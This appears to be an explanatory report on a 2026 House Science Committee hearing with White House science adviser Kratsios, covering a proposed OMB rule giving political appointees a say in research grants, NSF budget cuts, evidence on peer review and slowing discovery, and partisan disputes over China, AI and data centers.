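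The administration already tried to cap indirect costs in February 2025, when NIH announced a limit of 15 percent, well below the rates most research universities had negotiated. Universities and states sued, and a federal appeals court upheld a permanent injunction against the limit in 2026. Jenner & Block's *Back to School* calls the ruling a significant win for institutions.

Kratsios's report makes the same complaint. AIP's *White House science vision puts individuals before institutions* (2026) quotes its call to "rein in indirect cost recovery that supports administrative bloat" and spend the money on "real scientific infrastructure". But much of the overhead money already pays for infrastructure, and since 1991 federal rules have capped the administrative part of a university's rate at 26 percent. Universities must cover administrative costs above that cap from other funds. Cutting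 overhead further would therefore probably reduce funding for buildings and equipment as well as administration.

### The Golden Age report's recommendations

In written testimony published by the House Science Committee, Kratsios called the report's recommendations "bipartisan and nonpartisan" and summarised four of them. The examples in the table come from AIP and from *OSTP Report Outlines New Vision for the U.S. Research Enterprise* (2026), a summary by ASME, a society of mechanical engineers.

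| Recommendation | Example |
|---|---|
| Put individual scientists ahead of "legacy institutions" | Expand NSF's graduate research fellowships |
| Change how agencies allocate, distribute and assess research money | "Golden tickets" for unconventional proposals |
| Set national goals and turn discoveries into industrial strength | Give companies more access to DOE laboratories and NASA facilities |
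| Prepare research for AI | Build autonomous laboratories |

A golden ticket lets one reviewer recommend a proposal that the rest of a panel would reject. Suppose five reviewers score proposals from 1 to 5, with 5 the best. A safe proposal that gets a 4 from everyone beats a strange one that gets a 5 from two reviewers and a 2 from the other three, because the strange one averages 3.2. With a golden ticket, either reviewer who gave it a 5 could recommend it anyway. NSF's technology directorate is piloting the idea, and the Villum Foundation in Denmark has given its reviewers something similar since 2017.

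The report's preference for individuals is less clear than it sounds because, apart from the fellowships, many of the new recipients it favours are also organisations: start-ups, nonprofits, companies and NSF's X-Labs. A scientist at an X-Lab still works for an institution, though not a university.

Some of the ideas have support outside the administration. Eos noted that they largely match advice given in June by Marcia McNutt, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, who urged scientists to understand industry's needs and use AI to work more efficiently. Other scientists distrusted the report because of who would carry it out. Keivan Stassun, an astrophysicist whom Trump had removed from the National Science Board, said the report would speed up commercialisation "while underinvesting in the fundamental research" behind it. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists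 objected that it contained no protections for scientific independence. Neal Lane, a former NSF director, expected the administration to use it to justify further cuts.

### Liberal reviewers and well-connected applicants

According to FedScoop, Babin suggested that NSF's merit review is biased because it relies on academics, who lean liberal. He asked Kratsios how the grant rule would "restore accountability to the American people and elected officials". FedScoop does not report a direct answer.

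Professors lean left. *Homogenous* (Langbert, 2018) found about ten registered Democrats for every registered Republican among professors at 51 leading liberal arts colleges, though fewer than two for every Republican in engineering. But that doesn't show that politics affects how professors score grant proposals. A reviewer's politics seem unlikely to change an assessment of a new superconductor. Bias is more plausible in the social sciences, or when reviewers judge a project's value to society.

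As evidence about NSF, OMB cited a 2024 report by Senate Republicans, which found that 27 percent of NSF's new grants that year supported diversity initiatives or "other far-left perspectives", up from 0.29 percent in 2021. In a comment on the rule, House Science Committee Democrats (2026) called the numbers "entirely fabricated". That goes too far, since the Republicans published the grants they had counted, but their method was crude. They searched grant descriptions for keywords, so an applicant could end up on the list for addressing a goal that Congress had set in 2010, when it told NSF to count wider participation by women and minorities among the benefits of research.

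OMB also misstated the report's main figure. The Republicans had classed about 3,500 grants as questionable and said these were more than a tenth of all NSF's grants. OMB wrote that more than a tenth of a sample of over 3,000 grants, worth over $2 billion, had gone to questionable projects. That would be roughly 350 grants averaging almost $6 million each, far larger than a normal NSF grant.

Even if the 27 percent figure were right, it would be an awkward argument for the rule. Professors' politics can't have shifted that much in three years, so such a rapid change under one president looks more like the influence of the administration's priorities. The rule would give every later administration more of that influence. The American Council on Education (2026), which represents colleges and universities, warned of "a precedent that would last far beyond the administration".

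McClain Delaney defended the laboratories that universities provide. She also feared, according to MeriTalk, that money would go to applicants with connections to the administration instead of those with the best science. Kratsios argued that his report would restore a "gold standard" for American science, but that is an aim, and it leaves unclear what would prevent favouritism.

Her concern about connections applies more directly to the grant rule than to the report. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank, points out in *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) that an appointee could say a proposal did not advance the president's priorities when the real motive was to punish the applicant. An appointee could just as easily help a friend. Either would be hard to prove under this test, because an appointee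 could argue that almost any project advances, or fails to advance, a priority as broad as American leadership in technology.

According to Scientific American, Kratsios told the committee that the rule was necessary because of a "real decline" in proposals for groundbreaking or out-of-the-box ideas, and that NSF's awards would continue to be merit-based. OMB's summary of the rule gives other reasons, including waste, fraud and diversity programs, and doesn't mention a shortage of bold proposals.

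### Has discovery slowed?

Good evidence supports Kratsios's claim that research yields less for the effort than it used to. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares the number of researchers in several fields with the progress they made. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The paper estimates that research productivity across the American economy halves about every 13 years.

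But companies did most of the research on chips, without NSF panels or university overhead. If productivity fell there too, federal grantmaking can't be the main cause. Productivity may have fallen because the easy discoveries came first.

Researchers disagree more about whether science has become less original. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) analysed 45 million papers. It counted a paper as disruptive if later papers cited it without also citing the older work it built on, a sign that it had replaced that work. The average disruption score fell by more than 90 percent between 1945 and 2010, although the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. Holst and colleagues (2024) traced much of the fall to papers whose reference lists are missing from the data. These papers get the maximum score and are more common among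 older papers. Park and his colleagues replied that a decline remains after correcting for this.

Kratsios's main example, flat or falling drug approvals since the 1990s, is weaker than he has suggested. The Food and Drug Administration approved an average of about 31 new drugs a year in the 1990s and about 46 a year from 2015 to 2024. Comparing approvals with spending would make a better case, since the cost of developing each drug has risen greatly.

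### Do reviewers reject bold ideas?

The report's claim that review panels disadvantage unusual ideas is probably true to some extent. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment on a medical school's grant competition. They randomly assigned 150 proposals among 142 expert reviewers and measured novelty by how unusual each proposal's combination of topics was. The reviewers gave lower scores to the most novel proposals. Some of those proposals may have deserved their lower scores, because the experiment didn't follow what happened to the research.

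Reviewers are still good at recognising strong work. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, examined more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that those with better review scores produced more publications, citations and patents, even after accounting for the applicant's record. Their data cover only funded projects, so they can't show how many brilliant proposals NIH turned down.

Some evidence also supports the kind of grant Kratsios wants. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. The institute funds people instead of projects, for years at a time, and tolerates early failure. Its scientists produced almost twice as many papers in the top 1 percent by citations, though more generous funding may explain part of the difference. Most of them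 worked in university laboratories, so the study also supports McClain Delaney's position.

Scarce money may also discourage bold proposals. When a program funds one proposal in five, a panel can take a risk on one or two. NSF expected the president's FY2027 budget to lower the share funded to about one in 14, which would give both applicants and reviewers more reason to avoid risk.

### Would political appointees choose better?

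Nobody has tested this, but there is some evidence from a related question. Program directors at ARPA-E, DOE's agency for high-risk energy research, can overrule reviewers' rankings. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2017) found that the directors used this freedom to fund proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. It found no sign that these projects did worse in the short run. This is a good argument for golden tickets and for giving NSF's program officers more freedom.

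The ARPA-E example is a poor argument for appointees. The agency's directors are technical experts who look for promising ideas in their own fields, whereas appointees under the rule are supposed to look for agreement with the president's policies. An unusual proposal is less likely than a conventional one to match a list of priorities. In the 1960s, NSF supported Thomas Brock's work on bacteria in Yellowstone's hot springs, which had no obvious connection to any national goal. An enzyme from one of those bacteria later made it practical to copy DNA in the laboratory, which modern genetics depends on.

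In principle, an appointee could fund a bold proposal that reviewers had rated poorly, since the reviewers' advice wouldn't be binding. The August 2025 order even asks agencies to fund some research with the potential for long-term breakthroughs. But unlike a golden ticket, which gives an unusual proposal another chance at funding, the appointees' review mainly adds another stage at which any proposal can be rejected.

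Having appointees review grants would also take time. NSF made about 11,400 awards a year from FY2021 to FY2024, or around 45 every working day. Appointees could delegate the work, but careful review would make scientists wait longer for their money, and cursory review would add little accountability. The report's own proposals look like much better remedies for a slowdown in discovery or for timid panels than the rule Kratsios defended alongside them. The case for the rule has to rest on political control of public money, as Babin's did.

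### Half a million comments and a temporary ban

OMB received almost 500,000 comments on the rule by the July 13 deadline. The vast majority opposed a move away from independent peer review, according to the American Council on Education's *Higher Education Groups Warn OMB Rule Would Shift Grant Decisions* (2026). Organised campaigns can produce comments in bulk, so the count is not a reliable measure of public opinion. Two days before the hearing, Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) reported that opponents had also threatened to sue. Administration officials told reporters that the rule would add needed oversight and prevent waste of federal money.

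On July 6, Susan Collins of Maine, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, asked OMB to withdraw the parts of its proposed grant rule that could harm scientific and biomedical research and to allow at least 90 more days for comments. The committee's *Sen. Collins Asks OMB to Withdraw Parts of Grant Rule* (2026) contains her letter. OMB kept to its deadline and planned to finish the rule by October 1.

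The Senate then added a ban on the rule to its stopgap spending bill, which it passed 90 to 6 on August 8. After the House accepted the Senate's version, Trump signed it on September 2, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). Under the text in the Congressional Record (2026), neither this rule nor "a substantially similar rule" may "be issued or finalized" through December 11, 2026.

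The ban does not mention the August 2025 order, so appointees can keep reviewing grants under that order. According to AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal by a biology organisation, other agencies were writing parts of the rule into their own policies in November. NSF instead removed provisions based solely on OMB's proposal from its draft grant guidance.

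In early December the ban was still in force and OMB had not issued a final rule. The ban has its own end date, so a new stopgap that extended only funding would let it lapse, and OMB could finish the rule starting December 12.

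## Where did Republicans and Democrats stand?

The grant rule split the committee along party lines, but the parties were much closer on which fields the country should pursue. Kratsios told members that Washington had to become "opinionated about what the most important priorities are for America", according to *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026), a news agency report. He named AI, quantum computing, fusion energy and space. Lofgren later listed AI, quantum and fusion as her own priorities for legislation. They disagreed about whether the administration's cuts and handling of grants were helping or hurting those fields.

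### What Republicans praised

Babin wanted the committee to judge the budget by its priorities and results, not its size. In his opening statement, published by the House Science Committee, he praised the administration's executive order on defending computer systems against AI-enabled attacks, which he said worked with industry "rather than regulating it into the ground". He also praised its order on "gold standard science", which requires federally funded research to be reproducible, transparent and honest about uncertainty.

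Mike Haridopolos, whose Florida district includes the Kennedy Space Center, called it "a great year for science", FedScoop reports. He praised the administration's funding for NASA and for Artemis, the programme to return astronauts to the Moon. His praise fits Artemis better than the rest of NASA, because the FY2027 request would cut every part of the agency except human exploration. NASA's scientists still had most of their funding in 2026 because Congress had rejected a similar request the year before. Haridopolos also said he liked the idea of DOGE "because it's how we found so much wasteful spending". FedScoop gives no example of that waste, or any reply from Kratsios.

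Rich McCormick of Georgia asked how OSTP was strengthening the biotechnology workforce. Kratsios answered that he wanted biotechnology to be a priority for grants, according to Kuo. Grants do train people, but the request would cut NIST's biotechnology work by a third, and NSF was already spending much less on biology than in 2024. In his report, Kratsios also tells agencies to favour "the biological sciences over the life sciences", though many scientists use the two terms interchangeably. MeriTalk notes that he did not elaborate on this at the hearing.

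Matt Van Epps of Tennessee gave the longest list of achievements. In a transcript from his office, *Rep. Van Epps Speaks at SST Budget Hearing on Revitalizing American Scientific Research* (2026), he credited OSTP with supporting a proposed national framework for AI laws, an executive order on quantum technology and progress on nuclear energy. Trump had wanted three advanced test reactors to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4. Van Epps said four had done so.

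He then asked about his own bill, the Web of Biological Data Act, which would give researchers a single place to access high-quality biological data. Kratsios said the government had launched the Genesis Mission partly because the national laboratories held a lot of scientific data that AI could use. He said he would "love to learn more" about the bill but did not endorse it.

### Two arguments about China

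COSSA reports that members of both parties worried that China would overtake the United States, particularly in biotechnology and AI. The two parties drew opposite conclusions about the administration.

Babin said America was competing from a position of strength. He cited Stanford's AI Index, which put private investment in American AI companies at nearly $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times the Chinese figure. But he warned that China's best models trailed America's by only a few points on leading benchmarks, and that Beijing was targeting American universities and national laboratories to obtain research. Other Republicans raised America's dependence on Chinese suppliers in biotechnology and semiconductors.

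The investment figure is of little use in judging the budget before the committee because it excludes Chinese state funding, and private investors mostly pay for products and data centers rather than the basic research that NSF supports.

Lofgren proposed retitling the hearing "Unleashing the Golden Age of Science in the People's Republic of China". In her prepared remarks, she argued that cancelled grants, late awards and falling PhD admissions were "destroying the seed corn" of American science while China invested more and recruited researchers from the United States. The damage to American laboratories is better documented than the benefit to China. NSF made far fewer awards, and universities offered fewer PhD places. She gave no figures for how many scientists had left for China, so her claim that the administration's actions "only serve to strengthen the hand of China" rests mostly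 on the reasonable assumption that a rival gains when American research shrinks.

Witnesses had argued over the same problem at a Senate hearing the day before. Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology-policy think tank, raised concerns about the security of American data and the number of Chinese postdoctoral researchers allowed into the country, and wanted more regulation of universities' international partnerships. Julia Phillips, the former National Science Board member, replied that chronic underspending on NSF was a bigger threat than foreign PhD students, according to COSSA. A government can both protect its laboratories and fund them, but restrictions can hurt laboratories that depend on foreign talent. The defense bill that the House passed that week would bar certain foreign nationals from the non-public areas of DOE's laboratories, where much of the Genesis Mission's work takes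 place.

### Did anyone oppose the Genesis Mission?

No member appears to have opposed the mission itself. Lofgren did not mention it by name in her opening statement. The closest she came was to complain that "big new initiatives and promises mean nothing when agencies act capriciously". She asked Kratsios whether any of the $5 billion came from NSF's appropriation, and told him that the committee supported some large scientific projects.

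Democrats had good reasons not to attack the Genesis Mission. They generally support AI research, and AIP reports that the first awards involved 142 universities and 16 of DOE's 17 national laboratories. But the committee held no vote on the mission, and members who had no objection to it in principle could still oppose cutting chemistry or ecology to pay for it.

### Open-source AI

Van Epps asked Kratsios about Chinese companies that release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. He said American companies were turning to these models because they were cheaper and easier to customise and had fewer guardrails. He added that Kratsios's team had published a post that morning accusing the Chinese company Moonshot of using "large-scale covert distillation" to develop its K3 model. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually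 a stronger one. Van Epps asked how the government could protect American technology without giving up open innovation, and how OSTP was responding to the Chinese models.

Kratsios correctly said that open-source models and covert distillation were separate issues. A company can distill an American model and keep the result secret, or train an open model without copying anyone, so a ban on open models would not stop the copying. He said American leadership in AI depended on having both open and closed models, and that the administration was doing everything it could to help American open-source developers. In the published exchange, he named no specific measure for either problem.

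### Bill Foster's two warnings

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, objected to merging the expert committees that advise DOE's Office of Science. Until autumn 2025 the office had six, covering advanced computing, basic energy sciences, biological and environmental research, fusion, particle physics and nuclear physics. DOE replaced them with a single committee. According to Kuo's summary, Foster called it an "Uber committee" that might have only one expert in a field such as fusion.

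The old committees did detailed work. In 2023, a panel under the particle physics committee recommended which large experiments the United States should build over the next decade and which should wait. One fusion scientist on a general committee can't do the same for fusion, and has no colleague there to challenge a mistake. A single committee has an advantage in choosing between fields, because six separate committees have little reason to recommend less money for their own fields. The single committee could also set up specialist panels, which would answer much of Foster's objection if DOE appointed enough outside experts to them.

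Foster's second warning, as Kuo summarises it, was that a small, closed circle is making the decisions on AI and recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. AI companies already use their models for part of this work. Kuo doesn't say whether Foster meant the companies, the White House or both. Either way, the two warnings are related, because a government with fewer independent advisers has fewer people who can tell it when a company's assurances are wrong. Kuo doesn't report an answer from Kratsios to either warning.

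### Data centers, company stakes and the National Academies

Members of both parties asked about rising water and electricity prices near data centers. A large data center can force a utility to build new power plants and transmission lines, and households may pay part of the cost if regulators spread it across all customers. COSSA and Kuo report the questions but not Kratsios's replies. In September the House passed a bipartisan bill meant to make data centers cover their energy costs (Merino, 2026, *House passes bill to shield households from data center energy costs*).

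Lofgren also attacked the administration for taking ownership stakes in companies. In her prepared remarks, she accused the government of "bullying" companies into handing over shares in exchange for federal funding and wrote, "You're acting like a bunch of communists." According to AIP, she made a similar complaint when Kratsios testified in January, citing the government's stake of nearly 10 percent in Intel, its holdings in rare earth mining companies and its negotiations with quantum computing companies.

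The comparison with communism is overblown. The government acquired its Intel shares largely in return for grants it had already promised the company, and the shares carry no board seat. Her complaint about transparency is stronger. She said neither the public nor Congress knew how or when the government would sell the shares, or where any profit would go. Owning part of a company also gives the government a financial reason to favour that company over competitors when awarding research money. She raised this in an opening statement, not as a question, and accounts of the hearing include no response.

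The hearing also took place during a dispute over climate science. Three days earlier, Trump had ordered officials to consider suspending or debarring the National Academies from federal funding, according to *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies* (Zhang, 2026). The academies, private bodies that advise the government on science, had just published a report on how climate change affects extreme weather. Babin, McCormick and a third Republican subcommittee chairman had already written to the academies' president to question an earlier report on greenhouse gases. House Science Committee Republicans' *SST Leaders Request Information from NASEM on Greenhouse Gas Study* quotes them as saying that Congress relied on the academies to "operate free from political influence". By that standard they should also object to Trump's order, since an adviser that can lose its funding over an unwelcome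 report is not free from political influence. Published accounts of the hearing do not mention an exchange about the order.

### Where the parties agreed

Babin and Lofgren both cited the National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization Act, which would renew the federal programme for quantum research. The committee had approved it with support from both parties, along with bills on NASA and weather forecasting. Kratsios said the administration was interested in funding a "scientifically relevant quantum computer", Scientific American reported, but the budget request would cut NIST's quantum work.

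In June the committee also approved ten bipartisan AI bills. Babin's bill, the AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act, is meant to make federal scientific data easier to use with AI, one of the Genesis Mission's main aims. Another, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would authorize the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in law. After the hearing, GovCIO Media described the center as "newly authorized," but committee approval only sends a bill to the full House.

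This agreement covers research, data and testing more than regulation. In January, Lofgren said she generally supported the administration's AI Action Plan but that it did not do enough about the risks of AI. After the election, she called for "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation". Babin, by contrast, praised an order that avoided regulating industry.

The clearest joint opposition to the president's budget had come at an April 22 hearing on NASA. Members of both parties rejected the proposed 23 percent cut to the agency, according to *House Science Committee Opposes Cuts in NASA’s FY2027 Budget Request* (2026). Babin, a self-described budget hawk, said "Shortchanging NASA is simply not smart" and warned that China could take the lead in space. Lofgren said cuts of $5.6 billion were "not wise". Babin also complained that the committee could not properly assess the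 request because the administration was still reviewing NASA's spending plan for the current year.

Babin's district includes the Johnson Space Center, so local jobs may be part of why he defended NASA so firmly. But his argument would also apply to other agencies. If cutting NASA risks ceding leadership to China, cutting NSF by more than half could do the same in the fields NSF funds. His July statement did not address the size of the NSF cut.

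### Priorities and budgets

Republicans who praised the administration's priorities were not committing to its budget, since a member can rank quantum computing first whether the budget is $4 billion or $9 billion. The hearing also ended without a vote on money, because the Science Committee doesn't provide any. It writes authorization bills, which create programs and may recommend amounts. The Appropriations Committee writes the bills that supply the money, and the amounts can differ greatly. In 2022, Congress authorized about $15.6 billion for NSF in FY2024, but it later appropriated $9.06 billion.

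The House appropriators' bill sets NSF's budget at $7 billion, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill* (2026). The committee's Republican majority thus rejected most of the president's cut but accepted a smaller one, while Democrats objected to the cuts altogether.

Members who leave a president's budget request unchallenged because Congress will probably change it may find that an agency has begun to carry it out before Congress acts. At the April hearing, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said it was "long standing practice" for the agency to set its priorities by the lowest of the House figure, the Senate figure and the president's request. For NASA science in FY2027, the request is the lowest, at just over half the amount in the Senate draft. Committee Democrats had accused NASA of cutting programs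 in 2025 based on a request that Congress later rejected. Whitesides asked Isaacman to promise not to do it again, and he replied, "We will always follow the law."

### The committee after the election

Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate on November 3, 2026. The next morning, Lofgren announced that she would seek to chair the Science Committee (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee*, 2026). She has chaired other House committees but never this one.

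In August, Lofgren and Whitesides could only ask Kratsios for a briefing. The most important change will come in January 2027, when the new majority will set the hearing schedule and can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or produce documents. House rules also let a committee authorize its chair to issue them alone.

A subpoena doesn't guarantee a quick answer. If a witness refuses to comply, the House can sue, or it can hold the witness in contempt and refer the case to the president's own Justice Department. In 2019 a House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, who did not testify until 2021. Kratsios could raise similar objections to questions about his work as a presidential adviser, but they would be weaker for his work as director of OSTP. NSF's records may be easier to get than his testimony, because claims of confidentiality are usually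 strongest for the president's staff.

According to FedScoop, Lofgren wants to examine issues including DOE grant cancellations that targeted Democratic-leaning states, the apparent withholding of NSF's money, the reorganization that replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) research office, and political appointees' decisions on grants. In an interview with Curwood and Doering (2026), *A New Top Priority for House Democrats*, she also put the EPA and climate science on the committee's agenda for January.

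Lofgren wants new laws to be "more prescriptive on how money is spent". Deborah Ross told FedScoop that Congress should give the administration "much less discretion". The dispute over the 5 percent limit on cuts to NSF's directorates shows why it matters whether Congress puts such instructions in the law itself. But Lofgren's committee does not write the spending bills, so she would need the appropriators' help. Trump could also veto any bill, though vetoing a spending bill would risk shutting down his own programs.

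Tighter rules also have a drawback for science. If Congress fixes the amount for every field, NSF will find it harder to move money to a promising new area, and a future director whom Democrats trust would face the same limits.

Lofgren expects fusion and quantum research to keep their bipartisan support but thinks AI will be harder because it has become more political. Babin's spokesperson did not respond when FedScoop asked about his plans for the minority.
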